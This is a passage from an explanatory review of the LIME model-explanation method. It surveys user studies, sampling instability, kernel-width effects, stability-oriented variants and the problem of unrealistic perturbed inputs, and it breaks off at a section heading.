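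Even that result is weaker than its p-value of 0.014 suggests. If none of the ten combinations had any effect, and the statistical tests were independent, there would still be a 13 per cent chance of at least one result this strong. The students completed 39 tests, about four per combination, and the researchers advise caution because their intervals are so wide.

One of their film reviews shows why text may be harder. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited copy replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model rated it negative. LIME had given five words of the original, including the three that were replaced, weights smaller than 0.04, with an intercept of 0.91. A LIME weight estimates the effect of deleting "human", not of replacing it with "devoid", so a student who trusted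 these numbers would wrongly expect the positive rating to survive almost any edit.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaces the students with a learning program. After 16 training examples, the program predicted the model with 94.2 per cent accuracy when it had LIME explanations and 82.3 per cent when it had none. This matches the direction of the human result on tables but adds little to that result, because the program received the explanation for the same input whose output it had to predict. Hase and Bansal had ruled out this shortcut. With 100 training examples, the program reached 100 per cent.

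High ratings from users are poor evidence that an explanation method works. In a study by Hase and Bansal, students gave LIME an average rating of 5.36 out of 7 on tables and 4.78 on text for showing why the model "thought what it did". But they found no evidence that people predicted the model's output more accurately with explanations they rated highly. On text, Hase and Bansal estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points.

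### Faults that nobody has pointed out

In the studies so far, people either knew that something might be wrong or could see it as soon as LIME highlighted it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with a model that had less obvious problems. Six used a model designed to be readable, and the other five used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features with a formula from game theory. The researchers left out LIME because they wanted tools that also describe the whole model.

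For one of the problems, the researchers took a tenth of the high earners in a census table and changed their ages to 38, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants expressed doubt about this, although one question asked directly about age and income. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

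Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to mention a suspicion about the model or the data. A LIME chart would probably not prevent this, since it is also a list of names and bars that a reader can make up a story about.

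Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, directly tested whether it matters that people know what to look for. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that has no meaningful connection to the task, like the link between snow and wolves. The researchers trained image models to associate one class with a visual cue, which was a small text tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85 per cent of the time.

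They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Only some of the participants knew about the possible cues. Participants saw heat maps from SmoothGrad (a method based on gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each pixel), concept scores from TCAV, a ranking of influential training images, or no explanation. LIME was not among the methods.

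Among people who did not know about the cues, the median rating of the faulty model was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate, but not reject the model. Among people who did know, the median was 2 with TCAV but still 3 with the heat maps, so the heat maps were not decisive even for people who had been warned.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared explanations without human judges. Heat maps highlighted a visible tag when a faulty model relied on it, but they often highlighted the tag for sound models too, which would lead an engineer to look for a fault that doesn't exist. LIME should be less prone to this error because it measures what happens when the tag disappears, though the study provides no evidence either way.

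When the image had no tag, the heat maps of a faulty model gave little sign that anything was wrong. LIME has this limit by construction, because a mask can only remove components that the input contains, so no explanation of an untagged x-ray can give the tag a weight. An engineer who doesn't know about the tag has to come across a tagged image before LIME can reveal the fault.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a score for comparing explanation methods of any type when the cue is unknown, and argues that some methods may be effective. The two findings are compatible if explanations of faulty models differ from explanations of sound ones in ways that people overlook but a score can measure, although an engineer with only one model has no sound version to compare it with.

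In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LIME on faults called trojans. A trojan is a planted rule that makes a model give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger is present. For example, a smiley-face sticker anywhere in a picture made their image classifier answer "bullfrog" about 96 per cent of the time. They gave LIME and 15 other attribution methods 100 images that already contained such stickers, and measured how well each method's map matched the sticker's location, pixel by pixel.

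The baseline was an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using the classifier. On average, LIME beat it only modestly. The only method that consistently beat the edge detector was occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. This is a poor result for LIME on a task that should have suited it, since the trigger was compact, visible and almost solely responsible for the answer. A person might do somewhat better with LIME's maps than these scores suggest, because a pixel-by-pixel comparison penalises ragged borders that a person would overlook.

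Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that generate pictures of possible triggers without needing images that contain the trigger. The researchers showed each method's pictures to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. The task was hard even with these tools, as no single method led people to the right answer more than half the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

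### Biased models, and which task the evidence supports

More recent studies examine models that discriminate. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compares six ways of charting explanations of biased models. People understood the models best with LIME's charts, which had an average comprehension score of 41.2, compared with 39.7 for a SHAP chart and 23.0 for Anchors, which gives a rule that is enough to determine the prediction instead of giving weights. LIME's users were also among the more likely to perceive bias.

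People who understood a model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28), largely because they had perceived its bias. The models were biased, so lower trust was the right response. This is encouraging for LIME as a way of presenting a fault, but measuring perceived bias requires asking people about it, which alerts them to what they should look for.

A less encouraging result comes from *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), which gave three groups of 27 or 28 crowd workers explanations of a discriminatory model with different amounts of added detail, such as accuracy statistics. The added detail led to unjustified support for the model. The study concerns the information presented around an explanation, not LIME's weights in particular, but readers usually see LIME's output alongside other information too.

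The evidence that LIME helps people find faults is strongest when they already suspect the fault, or would recognise it on sight, and it corresponds to a component that LIME can remove. The best of this evidence comes from the newsgroup experiments. One promising but fragile result suggests that LIME helps people predict a model's behaviour on tabular data, but there is no sign that it does so on text. The main evidence that LIME helps people discover faults nobody suspects is the husky experiment, which had no control group and used an unusually conspicuous fault. Controlled studies of similar methods mostly suggest that they don't help people discover such faults.

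An engineer who suspects the hospital tag should run LIME on x-rays that contain it, explaining the diagnosis that the tag seems to make more likely. If LIME gives the tag a large weight, the engineer can confirm the fault by pasting the tag onto other x-rays and counting how often the diagnosis changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this check to make sure their faulty models really were faulty.

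## Why do repeated runs and small changes of settings give different explanations?

An engineer who runs LIME twice on the same x-ray may find the hospital tag ranked first in one explanation and fourth in the other, even though the classifier is the same. Each run draws new random masks, so it fits the surrogate to different masked copies of the x-ray. The explanation can also change if the engineer picks another kernel width or divides the image into different superpixels. Extra queries to the model make repeated runs agree, but they don't show which width or superpixels to use.

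These differences come largely from interactions between components. If a model's output were exactly a weighted sum over the mask, almost any sample of masks would give the same weights at any kernel width, and merging two components would add their weights. The model that scored "not good" has an interaction and is small enough that we can work out each effect by hand.

### Random masks and random weights

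The surrogate's weight for "good" averages the word's effect beside "not" (−0.2) and its effect alone (+0.4), and the average depends on which copies LIME happens to draw. Suppose a run draws eight copies, all with equal weight, and six of them contain "not". If "good" appears in half of those six and in half of the other two, its weight is (6 × −0.2 + 2 × 0.4)/8 = −0.05. If the next run draws two copies with "not" and six without, again with "good" in half of each group, the same four scores give a weight of +0.25.

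When a fair coin decides whether to keep each word, the weight of "good" varies between runs around a long-run value of +0.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.3/√n, where n is the number of copies. The standard deviation is 0.03 with 100 copies and 0.004 with 5,000, and halving it takes four times as many copies. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, prove that the error shrinks at this rate for tables when the model is a weighted sum of its columns. Tables have sampling noise even with such a model, because LIME also draws a random value within each range. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a bound with the same rate for a variant called C-LIME.

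LIME must query the model once for each copy, which limits how many copies an analyst can use. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that LIME could process only about 100 copies in 20 seconds when explaining an image classifier. Three runs of that size on one picture of a Bernese mountain dog highlighted noticeably different regions. Ribeiro and colleagues needed ten minutes for each explanation of the Inception network. Halving the error would require four times as many copies, which would take 40 minutes.

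Small errors in the weights can greatly change the list of components in the explanation. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest on 30 measurements of breast tumours and ran LIME 100 times on one case, with 1,000 copies per run and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared consistently across the runs. At each step, the Lasso adds the feature most correlated with what the surrogate has not yet accounted for. If two candidates are nearly tied, which one it adds depends on the random sample, and that choice affects every later step.

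### Kernel width and the sign of "good"

Kernel width would affect the explanation even if LIME used every possible mask. For example, the full text "not good" could have a weight of 1, each copy with one word removed a weight of a, and the empty text a weight of a². The narrower the kernel, the smaller a is.

Among the copies that contain "good", the one with "not" has weight 1 and the one without it has weight a. Among the copies that lack "good", the corresponding weights are a and a², which is the same ratio. The effect of "not" therefore cancels when we compare the two groups, and the least-squares weight of "good" is just the difference between their weighted averages:

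w(good) = (0.1 + 0.9a)/(1 + a) − (0.3a + 0.5a²)/(a + a²)

Dividing the top and bottom of the second fraction by a gives (0.3 + 0.5a)/(1 + a), so

w(good) = (−0.2 + 0.4a)/(1 + a) = −0.2 + 0.6a/(1 + a)

The same steps give w(not) = −0.8 + 0.6a/(1 + a).

| a | Weight of "good" | Weight of "not" | Surrogate for "not good" (model: 0.1) | Surrogate for the empty text (model: 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
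| 1 | +0.10 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | −0.08 | −0.68 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| close to 0 | −0.20 | −0.80 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

Depending on the width, "good" counts in favour of a positive review, against it, or not at all. Each row is the exact solution for its value of a, so none of these results is a mistake. The weight is an average of the word's two effects, and a sets the proportions. A reader needs an a close to zero to learn what happens if "good" alone disappears from the text, and an a of 1 to learn how "good" behaves across all the fragments of the text. No value of a is the correct one, because the choice depends on which of these the reader wants to know, and the model's scores can't determine that.

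The quality of the fit doesn't show which setting is right either. Weighted R² rises from 0.74 at a = 1 to 0.89 at a = 0.25, but only because the copies that the surrogate gets most wrong receive less weight. The surrogate's prediction for the empty text gets worse as a falls, and near a = 0 it exceeds 1, which is impossible for a score.

A narrow kernel also makes sampling noise worse. Suppose an image has 20 superpixels, each perturbed copy keeps each one with probability 1/2, and every missing superpixel multiplies the copy's weight by a. A smaller a means a narrower kernel. By the standard formula for effective sample size, 5,000 such copies are equivalent to about 600 equally weighted ones at a = 0.5, and about 11 at a = 0.25. Eleven copies are too few to estimate the surrogate's 21 parameters. Ribeiro and colleagues, however, wrote that weighting the copies makes LIME "fairly robust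 to sampling noise."

Knab and colleagues describe a variant, OptiLIME, that automatically searches for a width that balances stability against fidelity. This gives the analyst a rule for choosing the width, but a width chosen for its stability may still produce an explanation of something other than what the reader wanted to know. Zhou and colleagues add that OptiLIME does not improve stability at a given width.

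### What LIME's weights converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what LIME's weights for a table become as the number of copies grows. They assumed that the model is a weighted sum, f(x) = c₁x₁ + … + c_d x_d + b, and that LIME draws copies from a bell curve with the training data's mean μ and standard deviation σ. A copy x of the input ξ gets the weight exp(−‖x − ξ‖²/2ν²), where ν is the kernel width. As in the package, the surrogate is given only whether each column falls in the same quarter of the training data as the input. The weight of column j then converges to

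βⱼ = −cⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ))

Here αⱼ is the weighted share of copies that fall in the input's range for column j, and θⱼ measures how lopsidedly the copies lie around that range. The factor −θⱼ/(αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)) is the column's weighted average among copies inside the range minus its weighted average among copies outside.

The formula gives a weight of zero to a column that the model ignores. The sizes of the other weights are less trustworthy because the factor differs from column to column. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this by explaining the function 10x₁ − 10x₂ on data with ten columns, using 10,000 copies and a width of 1. The weights were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model relies equally on both columns. They advise readers not to take the sizes too seriously.

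At a width of 0.53, the second column's weight fell to zero. After weighting, the copies of a column form a bell curve centred at

(ν²μ + σ²ξ)/(ν² + σ²)

which lies between the training mean and the input's own value. If this centre lands exactly in the middle of the input's range, the copies inside and outside the range have the same average, and the column drops out of the explanation. For example, take a column with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its third quarter runs from 0 to 0.67, with a midpoint of 0.34. If the input's value is 0.42, the centre reaches 0.34 at a width of about 0.50, and at that width the weight is zero however strongly the model uses the column. Drawing more copies would only make LIME return this false zero more reliably.

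The package's default weights avoid this problem when the model is a weighted sum. They depend only on how many columns fall outside the input's ranges, so changing the width does not change a column's average inside or outside its range. The width still matters when components interact, as the "not good" example shows. Garreau and von Luxburg later found that the default implementation can also produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into blocks, such as decision trees.

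Dividing columns into ranges is part of the problem. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) analyses a version of LIME that uses no ranges and draws copies from a bell curve around the input. If the model is a weighted sum, this version's weights converge to the model's own weights at any kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg found that with ranges, even the surrogate's prediction for the original input is generally off by a fixed amount, however many copies LIME draws.

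### Where one component ends and the next begins

If we treat "not good" as a single component, there are only two masks, and the phrase gets a weight of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.40 at every kernel width and in every run that includes both masks. Splitting the phrase into words produces the interaction, and with it the sampling noise and the dependence on kernel width. Words are an obvious way to divide a text, but an image has no equally obvious division. For the shape detector that Garreau and Mardaoui studied, dividing the shape into four superpixels instead of one lowers the largest weight from about 1 to about 0.125, with the same model and image.

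*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) compares LIME's heat maps for 1,000 images when each image is divided into 50 superpixels and when it is divided into 150. It repeats the test with LIME-G, a version that fills removed superpixels with generated image content instead of grey. LIME-G's two maps were consistently more alike than LIME's, by about 200 per cent on two of the three similarity measures. Some of LIME's sensitivity to segmentation therefore seems to come from how it fills removed superpixels. The comparison slightly overstates both methods' sensitivity, because splitting a superpixel into three would divide its weight among the pieces and change the map even if the model had no interactions between regions.

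The colour used to fill occluded superpixels can change an explanation by itself. In an example from *LIMEtree* (2020), a classifier still labelled a photograph of a husky "Eskimo dog" with 77 per cent probability when the occluded superpixels were filled with average colours, but solid black changed the prediction drastically. According to *LIMEtree*, the boundaries between ranges of values bias explanations of tabular data in a similar way.

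### Sampling until the selection settles

S-LIME keeps LIME's procedure but lets a statistical test decide how many copies to draw. Each time the Lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two strongest candidates. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be their estimated correlations with what the surrogate has not yet accounted for. S-LIME accepts the stronger candidate if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z · √(2s²/n)

where s² estimates the variance of the difference for a single copy and Z is 1.645 for a 5 per cent error rate. The factor of 2 is there because a repeated run would have its own noise as well. If the gap is only half as large as it needs to be, S-LIME multiplies the number of copies by four and starts again. Two features that matter equally would keep it running forever, so users set a maximum.

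Zhou and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index, the number of features two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five features with four in common score 4/6, or 0.67. They applied the index to the tumour model and to a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements taken over 24 hours, which makes 600 features. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

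| Case | LIME, top feature | LIME, top five | S-LIME, top feature | S-LIME, top five | S-LIME's maximum copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 10,000 |
| Sepsis, patient 1 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Sepsis, patient 2 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 100,000 |

LIME had only 1,000 copies in each case, so the table mostly shows the effect of a larger sample. S-LIME's own contribution is to work out how large the sample must be for a particular input, which an analyst could otherwise learn only by repeating the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues aimed only to reduce sampling noise and left the kernel width and other settings to the user. They also warn that a weighted sum of a few features may approximate a recurrent network poorly.

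### Drawing different copies

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) moves the kernel into the sampling. One version, GLIME-Binomial, mostly draws copies near the original and counts all copies equally, whereas LIME draws distant copies and then gives them little weight. If LIME's kernel multiplies a copy's weight by a for each missing superpixel or word, GLIME-Binomial keeps each superpixel or word with probability 1/(1 + a). For "not good" at a = 0.25, it would draw the full text 64 per cent of the time, each single word 16 per cent and the empty text 4 per cent, in proportion to the kernel weights. Its explanations therefore converge to the same values as LIME's, usually from far fewer copies.

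Tan and colleagues argue that small kernel weights cause much of LIME's instability. On their definition of distance, each missing superpixel multiplies a copy's weight by e⁻¹⁶ (about one ten-millionth) at the default width of 0.25. In an image with 20 superpixels, a copy with half of them missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The copies then contribute almost nothing to the loss, so the ridge penalty dominates and shrinks all the surrogate's coefficients towards zero. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) also describes coefficients so small and uniform that no region stands out, and attributes them to plain random sampling.

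In tests on 100 photographs, two LIME explanations of the same image had an average Jaccard index of about 0.4 for their top 20 superpixels, even when LIME used more than 2,000 altered copies of the image. GLIME needed only 200 to 400 copies for stable results. LIME became more stable at narrow kernel widths when Tan and colleagues removed its kernel weights, which supports their view that the weights cause the instability. But with the cosine distance that the LIME package uses, a copy with half its superpixels missing keeps at least a quarter of the full weight, so their figures may overstate how unstable the package is in normal use.

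Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds small random amounts to the input's features instead of removing superpixels. This avoids having to choose a fill colour, but the weights then describe the effect of slight changes rather than removal. In a study with ten participants per task, people rated how well explanations of correct predictions matched their own understanding. GLIME's explanations averaged 3.37 out of 5 and LIME's averaged 2.96. These ratings measure plausibility, so they reveal little about faithfulness.

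*DLIME* (2019) removes the random sampling. It groups the training data into clusters in advance, uses the input's nearest neighbours to choose a cluster, and fits a linear regression to the real data points in it. Repeated runs give the same explanation because nothing in the procedure is random. However, the analyst needs the training data, which LIME was designed to do without, and the cluster may contain few points close to the input. In that case the explanation, though stable, describes a broad region of the data.

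### Adding prior knowledge

BayLIME combines LIME's estimate of each weight with a prior estimate from another source. In the simplest case, with one feature and equal kernel weights, the result is

w = [λ/(λ + E)] · w(prior) + [E/(λ + E)] · w(LIME)

where λ is the number of observations that the prior is worth, and E is the number of copies, scaled by their kernel weight and by how closely a weighted sum fits the model. If λ is 200 and E is 100, the prior contributes two thirds of the answer and the sampling noise falls to a third. The prior doesn't depend on the kernel either, so BayLIME is also less sensitive to the width.

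Zhao and colleagues took BayLIME's priors from explanations of similar inputs, from a gradient-based method, and from a tool that searches for trojans. They repeated each explanation 200 times on house-price data. With fewer than about 200 perturbed copies of the input, LIME's rankings agreed poorly between runs, and BayLIME's agreed better. Without an informative prior, BayLIME was indistinguishable from LIME.

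They also tested whether BayLIME could find trojan triggers in images of traffic signs, measuring how much the highlighted area overlapped the real trigger (1 is a perfect match). For one kind of trojan, the prior alone scored 0.000, LIME 0.385 and BayLIME 0.406. For another, the scores were 0.150, 0.599 and 0.637. BayLIME's gains over LIME are small, but they are more informative than the gains in consistency, because the researchers knew where the triggers were.

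### Choosing better superpixels

Two recent methods for images change the components as well as the sampling. SLICE, according to Knab and colleagues, selects superpixels using sign entropy, a measure of how unpredictably a weight switches between positive and negative, and fills gaps with an adaptive blur instead of a flat colour. Screening by sign entropy is sensible because a superpixel whose weight keeps changing sign is a poor basis for an explanation. DSEG-LIME divides the image with Segment Anything, a large model trained to outline objects, and arranges the pieces in a tree, so that a user can ask about a whole animal or just its head. People may find these pieces easier to understand, but a classifier needn't divide images the same way. If it relies on a texture that covers both the animal and the ground, outlining the animal will split that evidence between separate pieces.

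### Stable explanations that are wrong

Knab and colleagues list 48 LIME variants in their 2025 survey, 20 of them aimed at least partly at stability. They found no code for about half of the variants, and many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME. Papers that include another variant often choose S-LIME or BayLIME because code for those two is available. The published results therefore give an analyst little basis for choosing among the 20 variants aimed at stability.

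A method can also easily be stable without explaining the model. If BayLIME used no perturbed copies of the input, it would return its prior, which is the same in every run. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad".

GLIME-Binomial has a similar problem at very narrow kernel widths. At a width of 0.25, Tan and colleagues' formula removes each superpixel with a probability of about one in nine million. In 400 copies of an image with 40 superpixels, the expected number of removals is 0.002, so nearly every run would use 400 unaltered copies. If their experiments followed the formula, the method's stability at that width does not show that it found the regions that matter. This objection does not apply to wider kernels, where GLIME-Binomial also needed fewer copies than LIME.

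An analyst can test for sampling noise by running LIME again with a different random seed. They can also try other kernel widths without querying the model again, by refitting the surrogate to the recorded outputs. Changing the superpixels, however, requires querying the model on new perturbed copies of the image. An explanation can stay the same across seeds and still mislead. For example, the equal-weight fit to all four "not good" masks always gives "good" the same weight, with the wrong sign for that text.

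## What happens when the perturbed inputs are unlike real data?

Even a stable explanation may describe how the model behaves on inputs it will never receive in practice. For example, LIME has to paint something over the hospital tag on an x-ray to hide it, and the classifier may have learned nothing about x-rays with grey rectangles in the corner.

LIME has to replace the parts of an input it removes because most models can't process an input with missing parts. A convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, for example, slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels. Deleting words from a text avoids this problem, but the result may be something nobody would write. *LIME-LLM* (2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad".

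The replacement determines what a weight means. If LIME paints the tag black, the tag's weight compares the original x-ray with one that has a black rectangle. If LIME blurs it, the comparison is with an x-ray whose tag is illegible. The engineer probably wants a third comparison, with an x-ray that never had a tag. In a table, replacing an applicant's income with the average compares her with an average earner, while replacing it with a random draw from the data compares her with applicants in general.

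No flat colour is neutral for every image. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight ways of choosing the colour for a photograph that a classifier labelled "band-aid", including black, the average colour of the image and the average colour of the neighbouring superpixels. LIME failed to rank the band-aid first with any of the eight. A colour can fail because it resembles what it covers, or because the outline of the patch still reveals the object.

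### A 20-year-old with 30 years of work

Suppose a lender's model scores loan applicants from age and years of employment. In its training data, the 20-year-olds have never worked. Most 50-year-olds have worked for 30 years, but a few have never worked. LIME's package draws the values for each column separately, so when it explains the score of a 50-year-old with 30 years of work, some of the perturbed copies of that applicant are 20-year-olds with 30 years of work. The table shows two models that differ only in their scores for these impossible applicants.

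| Age | Years of work | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If all four rows count equally, the surrogate for model A gives age a weight of +0.40 and work a weight of +0.20. For model B, age gets zero and work gets +0.60. The two models give the same output for every real applicant, yet age is the main factor in one explanation and irrelevant in the other.

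LIME's kernel makes this worse because it gives more weight to samples closer to the original. The impossible applicant differs from the original in one column and the 20-year-old who has never worked differs in two, so the impossible applicant gets more weight in the fit.

Both explanations describe their models correctly, since the models do differ in the last row, but nothing in the training data determines the score there. Such an input is out-of-distribution, meaning it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates the same problem for Shapley values, the game-theory attributions behind SHAP. When two columns are correlated and the method draws them independently, some of the points lie where there is little or no training data, and the model has to extrapolate.

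### Black squares and crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how much the replacement alone changes an image classifier's answers, a distortion they call missingness bias. They blacked out square patches in 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and gave the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. When half of each image was black, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network seems to have been responding to the black squares, which make a photograph look a little like a crossword.

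The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least conspicuous patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. The perturbed copies that LIME makes have the same problem. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* examined 100,000 grey-masked copies of 200 images and found that the classifier predicted "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze" disproportionately often.

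Unrealistic inputs are a serious problem for LIME, which typically hides about half of an image. If the score for "flatworm" drops sharply no matter which patches are hidden, the perturbed copies contain little information about which patches matter.

Jain and colleagues tested the effect on LIME by explaining each prediction with eight different fill colours, including black, white, pure red and cyan. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked patches under different colours agreed hardly more than random lists would. This is a harsh test, because the LIME package's default fill is each superpixel's own average colour, which is much less jarring than pure cyan. But when they separately measured the classifier's predictions, the bias was about the same with the dataset's average colour as with black. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise images blurred all over, so blur leaves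 some of the evidence in place.

Another test measured how often the prediction changed when the patches that an explanation ranked highest were blacked out. The rankings compared were LIME's ranking for the network being tested, its rankings for two other networks, and a random one. On ResNet-50, all four changed the prediction at about the same rate. Black patches change ResNet-50's prediction almost wherever they are, so the test can't distinguish a good ranking from a random one on this network.

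A vision transformer can avoid the filler. It cuts the image into patches and converts each into a token that records the patch's content and position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the researchers could drop the tokens for the patches they wanted to remove. With patches missing, a transformer similar in size to ResNet-50 usually kept its original prediction or moved to a related one, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm. When they repeated the removal test on the transformer, removing patches in the order of LIME's own ranking changed predictions fastest, and much faster than removing them in random order.

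Part of this improvement comes from the transformer itself, which was less biased than ResNet-50 even when Jain and colleagues blacked out image patches instead of dropping the tokens. Dropping tokens also requires access to the model's internals, which LIME was designed not to need.

Transformers are also affected when an analyst blacks out patches in the usual way. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". When irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Random masks can reasonably cause some shift towards "healthy", because they sometimes cover the tumour, but the shift persisted when the researchers spared the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

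Their remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output scores z with a linear formula, Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete input. Across medical images, exam questions and tables, this often reduced the bias more than retraining the model did. They also found that a model's built-in handling of missing values is not always neutral. XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, accepts blank cells, but the blanks made the bias worse on two of the three tables. With MCal, the surrogate imitates the corrected model, so the explanation applies to the model in use only if the developer deploys the correction too.

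### Missing words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, ask why it should matter that perturbed inputs are unlike real data if the model really does respond as the explanation says. If replacing a word lowers a trained model's confidence, the replacement caused the drop. A model that had become familiar with such altered text in training would be a different model.

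Hase and colleagues answer that people take an explanation to show what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains a language model to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains each judgement by replacing the word with a blank token. Every explanation then depends on the model's score for a token that never appeared in training. That score depends largely on the model's random starting values and the designer's settings. They call such explanations socially misaligned, because they don't convey what readers think they convey. The explanations of the lender's two models are also socially misaligned, since they differ only because of scores that no data determined.

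To compare ways of removing words, the researchers trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, ten times each on two tasks, then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words at random. They treated a larger loss of accuracy as a sign that the inputs were less familiar to the models. The best methods were replacing the words with a special mask token and making the model's attention layers ignore them. Deleting the words, as LIME does by default, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews by up to 4.7 points more than the attention method did.

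The worst results often came from the most realistic replacement, which averages the model's predictions over plausible words suggested by a second language model. It was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method. But accuracy may be a poor measure of how familiar these inputs are to the model. If the second model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull", the sentence is ordinary, but the right answer may have changed.

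Hase and colleagues recommend training on masked texts as well as complete ones. For every text, they added a copy with the same label but most of its words missing. Accuracy on masked texts rose by as much as 22.9 points, while accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points. The choice of replacement for the missing words then made almost no difference.

The new training also changed how well explanations scored on a common test, which removes the words an explanation ranks highest and treats a large fall in the model's confidence as a sign of a good explanation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing LIME's top words lowered the confidence of the ordinary models by 52 points and that of the retrained models by 36. The researchers attribute such differences to the unfamiliar inputs, which make it easy to push confidence to an extreme. The fall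 may also be smaller because the retrained models learned to predict from less evidence.

### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tests explanation methods by retraining. Its procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaces the top-ranked share with an average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the modified images. If the top-ranked pixels were the informative ones, the new network should do badly.

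In "A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks", researchers first removed pixels from ImageNet pictures in random order. ResNet-50 classified 76.7 per cent of the intact pictures correctly. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but a network trained on such pictures reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the fall therefore came from the first network's unfamiliarity with altered pictures, since the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed. The researchers then tested real explanation methods, though not LIME, and found that three popular gradient-based methods did no better than random rankings.

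ROAR's weakness is that it never tests the model being explained. Suppose an x-ray classifier relies on the hospital tag, and an explanation correctly identifies the tag. ROAR blanks out the tag and trains a new classifier, which learns to use the lungs instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different one and that redundant information can hide the effect of a removal. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

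The retrained network can also use the positions of the removed pixels as a cue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If an explanation removes exactly the pixels of a heron, the network could recognize the heron from the shape of the hole.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR is also biased towards explanations that remove pixels in large blocks. Networks retrained on photographs of birds with half the pixels removed at random reached 71 per cent accuracy, but only 28 per cent when the same area was removed as a single random rectangle. The rectangle therefore scores far better on ROAR, although neither kind of removal uses any information about a model.

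Song and colleagues found that blurring an attribution map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring makes the removed pixels clump together, but it can't add information about the model, because the filter uses only the map. This is a particular concern when using ROAR to compare LIME with methods that score single pixels, because LIME's maps consist of superpixels and so are already made of blocks.

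Jain and colleagues also retrained a ResNet on images with half the patches black, and LIME's ranking for this model clearly beat the alternatives in the removal test. But they caution that findings about a retrained model may not hold for the original, which is the model an engineer needs to explain when investigating a classifier already in use.

### Filling the gap with something plausible

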